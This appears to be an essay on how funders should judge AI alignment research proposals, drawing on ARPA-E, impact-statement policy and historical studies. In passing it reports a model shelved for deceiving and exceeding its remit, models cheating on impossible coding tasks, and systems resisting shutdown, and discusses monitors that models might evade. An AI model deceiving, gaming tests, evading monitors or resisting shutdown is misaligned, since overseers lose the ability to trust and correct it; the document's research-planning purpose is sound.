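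In 2010 ARPA-E started a programme on storing electricity for the grid, a mission with a measurable goal. To get funding, a team had to project a cost of $100 per kilowatt-hour, low enough to transform the electricity industry. Azoulay and colleagues contrast this with the BRAIN Initiative, a US health research programme whose mission is to revolutionise understanding of the human brain. Nobody can measure in practice how well scientists understand the brain, so a manager could not tell which projects were on course.

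A technology's performance often follows an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the remaining gains get harder to find. The ARPA model suits the early part of the curve, when the technology exists but few people have explored it and it could still improve a lot.

Research is harder to put into use in some fields than in others. A new energy technology needs a lot of capital for demonstration and has to compete with established suppliers as soon as it reaches the market. Drug development has an easier path, because a start-up can take a drug through early trials and then sell it to a larger firm. Where no such path exists, good research may go unused unless a public agency helps bring it into use.

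The S-curve is easier to draw in hindsight than to use for prediction. The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) plotted how much information different technologies could store per dollar over a century. Magnetic tape seemed to have levelled off in the mid-1980s, but it later overtook printed paper. Magnetic disks seemed about to overtake paper around 1970, but then made only modest gains for 15 years. Punch cards improved a little and never caught up with paper. An applicant can show that few people have tried an approach, but not that the steep part of the curve comes next.

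Azoulay and colleagues place the ARPA model in Edison's quadrant because its managers do not seek understanding for its own sake. A project may still move into Pasteur's quadrant if it needs a scientific discovery to reach its target.

This seems to happen fairly often. *Simultaneous Pursuit of Discovery and Invention in the US Department of Energy* (Goldstein and Narayanamurti, 2017) compared nearly 4,000 awards that the department made from 2010 to 2015. The odds that an award produced both a patent and a scientific paper were at least five times higher for ARPA-E awards than for similar awards elsewhere in the department. Because odds differ slightly from probabilities, if 10% of ARPA-E awards had produced both, five times the odds would mean that about 2.2% of the others did, rather than 2%.

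An earlier analysis for the National Academies gives the separate rates:

| Funder | Awards with at least one paper | Awards with at least one patent |
|---|---|---|
| ARPA-E | 44% | 13% |
| Office of Science (basic research) | 27% | 2% |
| Office of Energy Efficiency and Renewable Energy (applied research) | 18% | 5% |

ARPA-E's researchers published more papers than the Office of Science's because their awards were larger and longer. After adjusting for such differences, the analysis found that the two groups published at the same rate. This is still evidence against Bush's warning, because ARPA-E's researchers published as much as the basic scientists while working towards practical targets.

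But papers and patents are outputs, and may not lead to profit. In *Patenting and Business Outcomes for Cleantech Startups*, Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues (2020) found that start-ups with ARPA-E money patented more than every comparison group. They also did better in business than rejected applicants, but their business results did not differ significantly from those of other clean-technology start-ups. Meeting the conditions for the ARPA model is therefore a reason to expect inventions, and a weaker reason to expect anyone to profit from them.

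### Vaccines and reading lessons

In *Nature* in 2008, Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson asked why research had done so much to prevent disease and so little to teach children to read, though many researchers had worked on both. ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* gives their answer as three rules for when research is likely to fix a social problem.

The technology has to embody most of the cause and effect that connects the problem to the solution. A vaccine does, so it works even in what Sarewitz and Nelson call a "notoriously dysfunctional" American health care system. How well a reading method works, by contrast, depends on the teacher and the school that use it.

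People must also be able to assess the effects by fairly clear and uncontroversial criteria. Vaccines have always had opponents, but their effect is hard to dispute when a disease disappears. By contrast, no method of teaching reading has won lasting, widespread acceptance, and Sarewitz and Nelson say there is no compelling evidence that methods have improved even over a century.

Finally, the research should improve an existing standardised technical core. The first vaccine came from folk wisdom and trial and error more than two centuries ago, and researchers have been improving on it ever since, but research on reading has no such core.

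Sarewitz and Nelson say that when a project fails the rules, nobody should advertise it as likely to solve the problem in the short or medium term. Its supporters should describe it as fundamental or exploratory work that might succeed in the long term and has a significant chance of failing. Sarewitz and Nelson do not say that funders should reject such projects, and an alignment funder could make this description a condition of the grant.

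The rules are a rough guide, though. Hill reports in *Three rules for technological fixes* that Sarewitz and Nelson, who wrote the rules, applied them to climate change and favoured research on capturing carbon dioxide from the air over research on low-carbon energy. Solar panels and batteries have since become far cheaper, while air capture still removes only a tiny share of emissions. Sarewitz and Nelson may have misapplied the rules, since a solar panel is also a standardised core that engineers can keep improving. If so, a grant panel could misapply them too. Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz suggest using the rules as a screening step in a wider process for choosing technologies, which seems about right.

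### Four alignment projects

The table applies the three tests to four typical projects. The first is an evaluation of a dangerous capability, such as breaking into a company's network. The second is a production monitor, which watches what a model does while customers use it and flags or blocks harmful actions. The third is a study of how training shapes a model's goals, and the fourth is a mathematical theory of agents, which are systems that choose actions to pursue a goal.

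| Project | Stokes's quadrant | Conditions for the ARPA model | Sarewitz and Nelson's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability evaluation | Edison | Meets them, though the methods are no longer new | Has a core to improve, but somebody has to act on the score |
| Production monitor | Edison | Meets them | Comes closest, if it blocks actions itself |
| Study of how training shapes goals | Pasteur | Lacks an agreed measure of success | Fails all three |
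| Mathematical theory of agents | Bohr or Pasteur | Lacks a measure and a technology | Fails all three |

The evaluation should have a complete route to impact. Developers already base release decisions partly on such tests, so the team can find out who would use this one and what they do now. The team should state what score would lead the user to act and what they would do. It also needs evidence that the score predicts what people can do with the model, which could come from a small trial where novices attempt the task with and without the model's help. The team can find out every part of this route, so a missing part means it hasn't done the work.

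A monitoring project also needs a complete route to impact, including the people who answer the monitor's alarms. Suppose a team promises to catch 95% of sabotage attempts, with one false alarm per 1,000 ordinary actions. If the model takes a million actions a day and ten of them are sabotage, the monitor catches nine or ten and raises about 1,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. The developer must either pay people to read about 1,000 alarms a day or let the monitor block actions automatically, which would annoy customers. The team should say which it expects and show that a developer would accept it. It should also show how well the monitor performs when a model is trying to evade it.

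A team **studying how goals form** can describe the start and end of its route to impact, but not the steps between. Stokes borrows a description of such work from the historian Gerald Holton, who wrote of "basic scientific ignorance that lies at the heart of a social problem". The team should therefore show that the ignorance is at the heart of the problem. For example, a developer choosing between two training methods may be unable to tell which is more likely to produce a model that hides its aims. The team can name who would use an answer, such as the staff who design training, without estimating the chance that they adopt it. It should also set out rival explanations of how goals form and an experiment that would tell them apart.

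If a funder requires a team to name a company and give a probability, the team will probably switch to a subject with an obvious user, as Effective Thesis' student did.

**The theory of agents** is the hardest to classify, because two people could want to prove the same theorem for different reasons. Suppose a mathematician wants to find the conditions under which any system that pursues a goal will resist being switched off. The work belongs in Pasteur's quadrant if the aim is to help developers avoid those conditions, and in Bohr's if the mathematician is pursuing the problem only because they find it beautiful.

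Abstract research can still be applied research. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* orders its topics roughly from most theoretical to most empirical, but every project, however theoretical, has to serve one of two practical aims. These are to prevent AI systems from taking dangerous actions even when they may attempt them, and to design systems that do not attempt them.

The funder can ask a theorist who has a use in view which assumption in practical alignment work the theorem would support or overturn, and how the idealised agent in the proof differs from a trained neural network. The theorist should also name an early result, such as a counterexample, that would show that the approach is failing. Asking for a user or a release decision would be unreasonable. If the theorist has no use in view, a safety funder should neither ask for a route to impact nor credit the project with one.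 Bohr's model changed the world, as Stokes notes, but it is an example chosen because it succeeded, so it isn't evidence of how often pure theory turns out to be useful.

### Where the tests disagree

The ARPA conditions favour a technology that few people have explored, while Sarewitz and Nelson favour one with an established core. A project can satisfy both if its technology already works in a crude form but still has much room to improve. The production monitor may be at that stage now. As evaluation methods mature, Sarewitz and Nelson's case for improving them gets stronger and the case for an ARPA-style programme gets weaker.

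They disagree more sharply about friction. A developer can ignore a dangerous-capability evaluation, and has a commercial reason to do so if the evaluation would delay a release. Azoulay and colleagues see this kind of obstacle as a reason for public funding, because private firms will not do enough of the work themselves. Sarewitz and Nelson see it as a reason to expect slow progress, because the benefit depends on institutions that the technology cannot fix.

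Both can be right, since friction affects two parts of the estimate of expected impact. Friction makes it less likely that someone else would have done the work anyway, which raises the value of the grant, but it also lowers the chance that anyone uses the result. A proposer who cites the lack of commercial interest as a reason for funding should therefore have to explain why developers will still adopt the result.

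The tests also disagree about the study of goals, but in a different way. The study is use-inspired basic research, which Stokes considered so important that he wanted a new agreement between science and government built around it. But it fails the measurability condition for an ARPA programme and all of Sarewitz and Nelson's rules. Failing these tests does not make the study a bad project, but an agency that manages by numerical targets should not run it, and its supporters should not promise safer models within two years. A funder who believes that dangerous systems will arrive within two years has a good reason to spend the money elsewhere, but that reason is about timing and applies equally to any slow project.

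### When the target replaces the goal

A measurable target can also do harm, because people work towards the number and lose sight of what it was for. A team with a target of catching 95% of planted sabotage attempts will get better at catching the kind of sabotage that its own staff think of planting. This danger is greater in alignment than in energy storage, where the target is close to the goal. A grid operator who buys a battery at $100 per kilowatt-hour gets the cheap storage it wanted, but nobody wants a high catch rate on planted attempts for its own sake. R-Judge's official score shows how poorly a safety score can measure safety, since it rewards a model for labelling everything unsafe.

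A good target can also spread beyond the programme that set it. Azoulay and colleagues report that ARPA-E's $100 threshold became the benchmark for the whole storage industry. This was useful because the threshold was sensible. A badly chosen safety score could spread the same way, and developers would then compete to raise it.

Arati Prabhakar, then DARPA's director, told the National Academies committee that there were "no viable metrics for judging success" in an agency that seeks transformational change. If she was right, it might be safest to set no targets and rely on expert judgement.

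The best argument for metrics is that a funder without a target has trouble noticing failure, and that several imperfect measures are better than one. The committee heard Prabhakar's warning and used metrics anyway, partly because energy research faces more political scrutiny than defence research. It counted papers, patents, follow-on funding and new companies, knowing what these would miss. Established firms, for example, scored poorly but may use results internally without publishing or patenting them.

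The committee also wrote case studies, which showed problems that the counts could not. In a programme on new semiconductor materials, it approved of the choice of projects but noticed that most of the big manufacturers were absent, so few companies would be able to make the devices if the research succeeded.

An alignment funder can similarly ask the monitor's team to describe how the monitor could meet its target and still fail to stop sabotage, then pay a separate group to plant sabotage attempts that the team has never seen. A monitor that passes this test could still miss real sabotage, because the second group has blind spots too and a future model may find methods that neither group thought of. But if the monitor fails, the team finds out before a developer relies on it.

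The reply works less well for the study of goals, where any available number, such as a count of papers or a score on an existing benchmark, would be a poor measure of understanding. A prediction would be better. Before training two models in different ways, the team could write down which one will cheat more often on impossible coding tasks, and by how much. One correct prediction could be luck, so the team would have to repeat this across many pairs and do better than someone who knows only the models' sizes and what developers already report about them. Even then, the team would have shown only that it can predict cheating in today's models, which is a small part of knowing how goals form.

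## Checking who would use the result

In the invented project to test whether a model's stated reasons leave out what drives its answers, the team estimated a 0.3 chance that a developer would adopt a working test and a 0.2 chance that the test would then change a decision. Together, these guesses lower the project's estimated chance of impact more than the doubts about the method do. They are also easier to check, because a reviewer can ask a safety team this week whether it wants the result, while finding out whether the method works requires running the experiment.

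### Four checks

A proposal should name the team, and preferably the person, that would use the result. "Frontier developers" is too vague, because a company's interpretability researchers might welcome the result while the staff who advise on releases have never heard of it.

The reviewer can then ask that person what decision they face and when. Release decisions come often. Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, followed it with two more models the same month, and planned another for October. A team that misses one release may influence the next, but its test has to fit between the end of training and the launch. If the test needs six weeks of human labelling, the safety team can't use it, however accurate it is. Other decisions, such as the choice of training method for a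 new generation of models, come only once, so a result that arrives a month late may be useless.

A team with a real user would hand over the code first and write the paper afterwards, because publishing is slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the nonprofit evaluator Apollo Research, says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that publishing at even the fastest conferences takes about three months.

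The next question is what evidence would change the decision. Suppose the safety team thinks there is a 5% chance that a new model is hiding dangerous reasons, and would advise a delay only if that chance rose above 50%. The proposed test would catch 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flag 10% of sound ones. Of 1,000 such models, 50 would be dangerous, and the test would flag 40 of them, along with 95 of the 950 sound ones. A flagged model would therefore have about a 30% chance of being dangerous (40 ÷ 135), so the team would advise release whatever the test showed.

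Catching every dangerous model would raise the figure only to 34%, while cutting false alarms from 10% to 4% would raise it to 51%, just enough to change the advice. A project team that never asked what would change the advice might spend two years improving the detection rate instead. The team should also ask what form the result must take. A safety team may need code that runs on the company's own systems, while a regulator may need a written procedure that any competent laboratory can follow.

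Finally, the team has to confirm it can get the models and data. The leading models are closed to almost everyone but their developers, and David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that many researchers feel they must join a company to study them. Even joining may not be enough, as some employees report having little more access than academics. The invented test needs a model's full written reasoning, so if a developer shows outsiders only a summary, the project can't start. The project team could develop its method on models anyone can download, but the safety team would still want to see it work on the model it has to decide about.

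Access can also come with limits on what the team may publish. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers for unflattering implications, and that this review affected which projects people were willing to start. This is one anonymous account, but a team that depends on a developer's help should get a written agreement on what it can publish if the model does badly.

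### Four kinds of user

| User | Decision | What the user needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's safety team | Whether to advise release, and with what safeguards | A test that runs within days and has known error rates | Its employer may overrule it |
| Outside evaluator | Which tests to run and what to report | A method that works with the access developers allow | It can report a danger but can't stop a release |
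| Regulator | What to require, and whether a company has complied | A documented procedure that holds up when a company disputes it | It acts slowly and only within its legal powers |
| Other researchers | Which methods to build on or abandon | Enough detail to repeat the work | They need a user of their own |

A safety team is closest to the decision, so it is the obvious user of the invented test. But it also has the staff, the models and the motive to build the same test itself, so a reviewer who calls the team should ask whether it has already started and, if not, why not. It is good news for the project if the team simply hasn't had time, but not if the team doesn't think the test matters.

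Outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, can be quicker to try a new method because testing models is their whole job. But they are not entirely separate from developers. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from frontier developers, and it has hired people from Coefficient Giving, which is also Transformer's main funder. Transformer's sources generally thought that people handled these ties in good faith. Even so, an evaluator that needs a developer's permission to test a model has a reason to avoid methods the developer dislikes.

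Unlike the other two users, a regulator can require a company to act. It will probably want older and simpler evidence than a safety team would act on, because the company's lawyers may challenge that evidence. A new test supported by only one paper is unlikely to qualify, so a project intended for a regulator should budget for replication and for writing a standard.

Other researchers are the easiest users to find, but they are also the easiest to overrate, because their own work has to succeed before the result can affect a developer's decision. If another team has a 50% chance of building on the result, and its project then has a 6% chance of changing a developer's decision, the result has a 3% chance of changing a decision through that team. For the study of how training shapes a model's goals, though, other researchers may be the only users the proposal can honestly name. The proposal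 should then say what they would do differently, such as abandon a training method they now think is safe, and show that they don't already have the result. Transformer reports complaints from language-processing researchers that newcomers to interpretability often rediscover existing methods because they don't engage with mainstream academic venues.

### What happened when funders asked for impact in advance

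Public funders have asked applicants who would use their research for decades, and their experience has been mostly discouraging. Research Councils UK (RCUK), which represented Britain's main public research funders, introduced Pathways to Impact in 2009. Applicants wrote a two-page plan for working with people outside universities and a summary of up to 4,000 characters on who would benefit and how, according to the University of Manchester's *Changes to UKRI Pathways to Impact*. RCUK (2015) described the aim as making applicants consider from the outset who might benefit and what would help the research reach them. From April 2015, RCUK made an acceptable statement a condition of funding. Applicants who saw no route to impact could explain why in the statement.

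UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which replaced RCUK, stopped requiring both documents on 1 March 2020. Research Professional News' *Memo reveals plans to scrap Pathways to Impact and Summary Impact statement* describes an internal memo that presented the change as a way to cut bureaucracy. Benneworth and Olmos Peñuela's *Coherence Front to Back Key to Usable Impact Statements* (2020) quotes the memo in its introduction. The memo credited the requirement with changing research culture, but said that in most cases the information did not help UKRI make better funding decisions.

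UKRI kept asking about impact. Laegran explains in *UKRI* that applicants now had to cover it in the main case for their research, with no extra pages. When UKRI (2022) surveyed researchers about how this was working, it said it did not intend to bring the old form back.

Interviews with applicants suggest why the statements were so uninformative. *Artifice or integrity in the marketization of research impact* (Chubb and Watermeyer, 2016) draws on interviews with 50 academics about the statements they had written. All were senior staff at two research-intensive universities, one in the UK and one in Australia, and some had also reviewed other people's statements, according to Times Higher Education. Interviewees called their predictions "charades" and "made-up stories". *Impact sensationalism* (2016), Chubb and Watermeyer's own summary of the work, quotes one UK professor: "If I want to do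 basic science I have to tell you lies." Another didn't believe such claims but expected them to help win the money. This tension was greatest in theoretical and "blue skies" research, where applicants had the least idea who might use the result.

Not everyone thought this was dishonest. An Australian lecturer said applicants were only being imaginative about how their work might fit into a bigger picture. The study covered 50 people from two universities, so it can't show how common exaggeration is, and Chubb and Watermeyer relied on what people said about their statements rather than checking them against events. Their interviewees also disagreed about whether impact affected their grant reviews. Still, academics have little reason to make up stories about their own exaggeration.

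Ma, Luo and colleagues (2020), in *How to evaluate ex ante impact*, analysed what reviewers wrote about impact in applications to a 2016 Science Foundation Ireland programme. They used 261 reviewer reports, according to Research Impact Canada's *How to evaluate ex ante impact of funding proposals*. The programme defined impact broadly, from links with industry to health, quality of life and creative work, but reviewers favoured short-term, tangible benefits, particularly commercial ones. They often discussed scientific impact, although the section was meant for economic and societal impact. They wrote more concretely about how applicants planned to achieve impact than about the impact itself. Some said they could not judge long-term impact at all because it depended on what the research found.

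Research Impact Canada makes the good objection that reviewers also judge experiments that have not happened yet. They judge these by the team's record, equipment and methods, and could judge impact by the team's past impact, partners and access to users. On this view, Science Foundation Ireland was asking the wrong people, since scientists know how to assess science but not plans for getting it used.

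The US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research in most fields, has kept its requirement for longer. NSF (2022) traces the idea back to at least the 1960s, but "broader impacts" became a separate criterion only in 1997, when NSF reduced its four criteria to that and "intellectual merit". Broader impacts include teaching, research infrastructure, communicating results and bringing underrepresented groups into science, which means many are activities alongside the research rather than uses of its findings.

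In *Achieving Broader Impacts in the National Science Foundation, Division of Environmental Biology*, Watts, George and Levey (2015) followed these promises from proposal to final report in that division, where one of the three worked. They examined 596 proposals, according to the press release *Broader impacts in NSF's Division of Environmental Biology leave hope for improvement* (2015). Reviewers often said nothing about the broader impacts, and project reports often lacked the detail needed to tell whether researchers had kept their promises. Researchers reported about as many activities in teaching, infrastructure and dissemination as they had proposed. But they proposed more than twice as many activities for underrepresented groups as they reported. Some of that gap may be underreporting, but Watts and colleagues also suspect that this work is harder to do.

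Ten years later, many of NSF's own staff were still unsure how to apply the criterion. In a survey by the National Science Board (2025), which oversees NSF, 96% said it was clear how to assess intellectual merit, but 53% said the same of broader impacts. 61% gave more weight to intellectual merit and 5% to broader impacts. The samples were small (204 and 232 people; National Science Board, 2026). The board has proposed renaming the criterion "Societal Benefits", recruiting more reviewers from industry, and tracking outcomes with consistent measures. Tracking outcomes matters most for checking whether projects deliver the impacts they promise, and the proposal comes 28 years after NSF made broader impacts a separate criterion.

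### Why unchecked claims drift

Promising a lot in an impact statement takes about as much effort as promising a little. Suppose two teams have equally good science, and a developer has a 5% chance of using either result. One team writes that adoption is unlikely but would matter. The other writes that developers will adopt its method. A reviewer who can't tell which claim is accurate gives the second team a higher score, and the first team either changes its style or stops applying. After a few rounds, every applicant promises adoption, and reviewers learn nothing from the promise. This can happen without anyone lying, because applicants only have to imitate successful proposals.

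Applicants also tend to claim whatever reviewers like. At Science Foundation Ireland, that would have meant promising products and jobs within a few years, even for research whose main value lay elsewhere. In alignment, it would probably mean naming a famous developer as the expected user.

Aidan Byrne, a former head of the Australian Research Council, disputed this picture when Chubb and Watermeyer's study came out. He said that a few proposals had gone too far but most were accurate, and that expert reviewers have a sharp sense of what is plausible. He may be right about wild claims, but reviewers also have to distinguish a 5% chance of adoption from a 30% one, and both sound plausible. People get better at such judgements when they find out how earlier ones turned out, and NSF's project reports often had too little detail for reviewers to do that.

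How the question is asked can make things worse. Mathematica's *A Review of Funder Instructions and Grant Reviewer Practices*, a survey of the research literature for NSF, found that funders and reviewers examined both the promise and the plan when they judged intellectual merit. For broader impacts, they seemed to look mainly at the promised outcome, which is the part an applicant can inflate most easily, and less at how anyone would reach it. The Irish reviewers had more to say about plans, perhaps because a plan gives a reviewer something specific to question.

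### The case for asking anyway

Supporters of impact statements also argue that writing them can be worthwhile even if the predictions are wrong. Lai Ma, who led the Irish study, argues in *Works of fiction* (2020) that writing a statement prompts researchers to plan activities that could produce impact. For example, a team that has to name a user may contact one, learn that the user needs fewer false alarms, and redesign the experiment.

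In its memo, UKRI credited the Pathways to Impact requirement with helping to change research culture, even as it dropped the requirement. Fenby-Hulse, who managed research impact at a British university, agrees in *Ending Pathways to Impact statements should signal the start of wider changes* that the statements gave researchers a strong incentive to think about wider effects. But he calls them a "blunt tool" and doubts that they led to significant benefits that would not have happened otherwise. He also cites a 2017 survey of early-career researchers in which 35% had never heard of Pathways to Impact and another 35% had heard of it but didn't know what it was. Many early-career researchers have yet to lead a grant application, so senior staff may have known more, but this is still a poor result eight years into a policy meant to change how researchers think.

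If the benefit comes from planning, the funder doesn't have to score the statement. It could choose projects on other grounds, then ask for the plan before releasing the money, when the applicant has less reason to exaggerate. Ma suggests a compromise in which reviewers judge whether the promised product is feasible if a programme has a specific, short-term goal. For exploratory research, they would judge the applicant's concrete plans and existing partnerships, but not the eventual impact.

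### Results that reached a decision

A test result can lead a frontier developer to give up a release, as happened in September 2026. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that OpenAI confirmed it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short on safety. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that it had scored poorly on alignment tests, as Jackson (2026) reports in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*. It was more prone than earlier models to deceive and to go beyond what it was supposed to do. OpenAI had a commercial reason to release it anyway because, according to Gangwar, people expected a major improvement in handling tasks without human help.

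The invented project's team needed this kind of evidence to estimate the chance that a test would change a decision. It is a reason to raise their estimate of 0.2, though it is unclear by how much. A company has less reason to announce that it sold a model despite a failed test, so the public record probably overstates how often tests change decisions.

The case is much less informative about the 0.3 chance of adoption, because OpenAI ran the tests internally. Its staff may have borrowed from published research, but the decision isn't evidence that they did, or that they would have acted on a warning from outsiders. The same limit applies to Anthropic's production monitors, which draw on work by its own interpretability team. An outside team can use such cases to learn what kind of evidence a developer acts on, and should then ask for a trial.

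Jackson praises OpenAI's decision but argues that a private company should not be the one to make it. New state laws limit that discretion slightly. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026), California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish safety frameworks since January 2026 and to report incidents within 15 days. From January 2027, New York will require safety frameworks from developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines there reach $1 million for a first violation, which is less than 0.2% of such a company's revenue. Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

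A duty to publish a framework gives a safety team a commitment it can hold its employer to, but a company can write its framework around tests it already has. The audits are more promising for outside researchers, because auditors will need methods and may not have their own. However, an auditor who only checks whether a company followed its framework would have no use for a new test unless the framework included it. A two-year project that starts in January 2027 would also end after the first year of audits, when auditors will already have chosen their first methods. The invented project's team should therefore talk to likely auditors before it designs the test.

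### Signs of a real user

Any team can promise that its result will be adopted, so a funder should look for evidence that is hard to get without a real user. Suppose 100 teams apply and all claim to have a user, but only 20 do. A claim is then right 20% of the time. Now suppose the funder asks for a signed agreement to try the result, and 16 of those 20 teams get one, along with four of the other 80. Of the teams with an agreement, 80% have a real user. Requiring an agreement would exclude four teams that do have a user, which is a reason to treat it as strong evidence rather than a condition.

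In *Future impact*, Benneworth and Olmos Peñuela (2020) suggest looking at how early users get involved. Researchers have usually settled how to frame the problem by the time they submit a proposal, but they can still change the method and analysis. If the framing comes from a user's question, or users help to collect the data, the later work depends on what those users know, so the team can't easily leave them out. A promise to hold a workshop at the end commits the team to very little. This reasoning is plausible, but to find out how well early involvement predicts use, a funder would need records of which results people went on to use.

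A named contact is the weakest of the useful signs, because many alignment researchers in London and the San Francisco Bay Area have friends at the companies they study and can easily get a friendly letter. The contact is more informative if the reviewer calls them without the applicant on the line and asks what they would do if the test flagged their next model. Someone who has thought about using the test will have an answer, perhaps including objections.

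Shared data or model access is better evidence that a company would use the result, because somebody there has had to persuade its lawyers and engineers. It also determines whether the experiment can run. A trial date is useful because the estimate of adoption should fall if the date passes without a trial.

Co-funding costs the user the most, so it is the hardest sign of interest to fake. But a developer willing to pay half might have paid for the whole project without the funder. A developer that pays may also expect a say in what the team publishes. The funder could keep control of publication and ask the developer to contribute staff time and computing instead of money.

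The team studying how goals form would need only modest evidence that someone would use its results. For example, a researcher who designs training at an AI developer could agree to read the team's predictions before the company trains its next two models.

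## Comparing the forecast with past mission-oriented programmes

A team may have a named user, a trial date and access to the models, and still be wrong about how its result will help. One check on its forecast is how often similar projects succeeded in the past (the base rate). For a theory of impact, success means that the research proved useful by the route its supporters described, for the purpose they named and by the date they gave. Few funders recorded all of this. Most of the evidence comes from people who started with something useful and traced the research behind it.

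### Weapons traced back to their research

In the mid-1960s the US Department of Defense investigated what it had gained from about $10 billion of research since 1945. Chalmers Sherwin and Raymond Isenson, who ran the inquiry, published its main results in *Science* in 1967. The full account is *Project HINDSIGHT* (1969), from the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering.

Teams of engineers and scientists studied 20 pieces of military equipment, including missiles, torpedoes, a cargo aircraft and a howitzer. Where they could, they compared each one with the equipment it replaced and looked for knowledge that the older version had not used. They asked the designers where each new idea came from, then questioned each source in turn until they reached whoever had the idea first. They counted an idea and the first work to show that it was feasible as one "event".

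The teams documented 710 events, which they thought were a third to a half of what a more exhaustive search might have found. About 91% were technology and the rest were science. Sherwin and Isenson classed two events (0.3%) as research with no practical need in view. In 61% of all events, the researchers were working towards a specific piece of equipment.

Research also seemed to serve those who paid for it. The department provided about $10 billion of the roughly $16 billion that it, industry and other agencies spent on relevant research. In proportion to its spending, it would have funded about 60% of the useful events, but it directly funded about 85%.

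The results were fairly repeatable. Two teams studied the same torpedo separately. One investigated almost 40% more events than the other, but its list still included about 90% of the other team's events. The two lists also largely matched on who had done the research and who had paid for it.

The record on schedules was worse. The department began developing the BULLPUP missile, the C-141 cargo aircraft and the LANCE missile after receiving assurances that the necessary knowledge was already available, but the dates of the events showed that it wasn't. For LANCE, about 41% of the events came after development had started. According to the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, designers judge a new system by extrapolating from systems they have already built, and the more advanced the system, the further they have to extrapolate.

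Some of the most useful research came from programmes that an assessor in 1960 would have recorded as failures because they had not met their aims. The Air Force's NAVAHO missile never entered service, mainly because ballistic missiles overtook it. But when the teams traced the origins of the guidance systems, onboard computers and liquid-fuel engines in later missiles, aircraft and submarines, they repeatedly found work done for NAVAHO. The Army's DART anti-tank missile never went into production either, but it needed a gyroscope at a fraction of the usual price, and work on that problem later gave the BULLPUP missile a cheap gyroscope.

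### Why a second study found the opposite

*Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968), a study the US National Science Foundation commissioned from the Illinois Institute of Technology, traced the history of five innovations: magnetic ferrites (materials used in computer memory), the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope and matrix isolation (a technique for studying reactive chemicals by freezing them in an inert solid). About 70% of the events behind them were "nonmission" research, done for the sake of knowledge. About 20% were mission-oriented research and 10% were development.

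| | Project Hindsight | TRACES |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Military equipment, usually with a predecessor | Five mostly civilian innovations |
| Look-back period | About 20 years | A century or more in some cases |
| What counted | Knowledge that the predecessor had not used | Any key step towards the innovation |
| Share with no use in view | 0.3% | About 70% |

People often attribute the disagreement to the look-back period. In TRACES, 70% of the nonmission events had already happened 20 years before the innovation, compared with 38% of the mission-oriented ones. For example, the history of ferrites starts with crystal chemistry in 1895. The computer memories that used them went on sale in the early 1950s, so a team that looked back only 20 years would have missed the chemistry.

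But the look-back period can explain only part of the gap. Suppose TRACES had 100 events, of which 70 were nonmission, 20 mission-oriented and 10 development. A 20-year limit would leave 21 nonmission events, about 12 mission-oriented events and, if the development events were all recent, all 10 of them. The nonmission share would fall from 70% to 48%, still far above 0.3%.

Most of the remaining gap probably comes from what each study counted. The Hindsight teams looked for differences between a new weapon and an old one, so they left out any science that both had used. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering acknowledges that uses of Newton's laws, Maxwell's equations or Ohm's law would have far outnumbered the recent events if the teams had counted each one. The TRACES researchers chose innovations that had no close predecessor, so they counted the underlying science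 too. Their rules for classifying events were also looser, and a separate team applied them to each innovation.

Both studies counted events without weighting them by importance, so an invention like the transistor can count no more than a slightly better fuel. The transistor was one of only two cases in which the Hindsight teams found that recent science had given engineers a fundamentally new way to reach a goal.

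An article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine's *Special Issue on ISTAS 2018* (2019) defends the 20-year limit. It argues that if the limit had cut off a lot of relevant research, many Hindsight events should have been near the limit, but their number was already falling well before it. This is a fair argument about the improvement of existing weapons. It is weaker for science in general, because the Hindsight teams would have ignored shared knowledge however far back they looked.

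Each study also suited its funder. The Defense Department wanted to manage research towards weapons, and the National Science Foundation wanted to justify research without a mission. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering cautioned, though, that its results supported no valid conclusion about the long-term value of undirected research.

### The same argument in medicine

Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps, two American medical researchers, tried to settle the question for medicine in *Scientific Basis for the Support of Biomedical Science* (1976). They asked physicians to choose the ten most important advances in treating the heart, blood vessels and lungs over about 30 years. The choices included open-heart surgery and drugs for high blood pressure. With consultants' help, Comroe and Dripps then identified what doctors had needed to know before each advance was possible,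 and selected 529 key articles that had supplied that knowledge.

Of those articles, 41% were not clinically oriented, meaning their authors had shown no interest in diagnosing, treating or preventing a disease. About 62% of the key work was basic research, meaning it looked for the mechanism behind something. That 62% includes the roughly 25% of key work that was related to a clinical problem, which Stokes would have put in Pasteur's quadrant.

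The result depended heavily on judgement. Comroe and Dripps wanted to show Congress the value of basic research, and they had the final say on which articles were essential. Jonathan Grant, Liz Green and Barbara Mason tried to repeat the exercise in *Basic research and health* (2003) and concluded that the method was not repeatable, reliable or valid. When they used a citation-based method to study advances in newborn care, they found that between 2% and 21% of the underlying research was basic. Newborn care may depend less on basic research than heart surgery does, but even then a funder should not assume that 41% or 62% applies across medicine.

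### Why successes cannot give a success rate

Even a perfect trace would not give a funder the base rate they need, which is the share of research of a given kind that turned out to be useful. A trace starts with successes, so it shows only what share of the useful research was of that kind.

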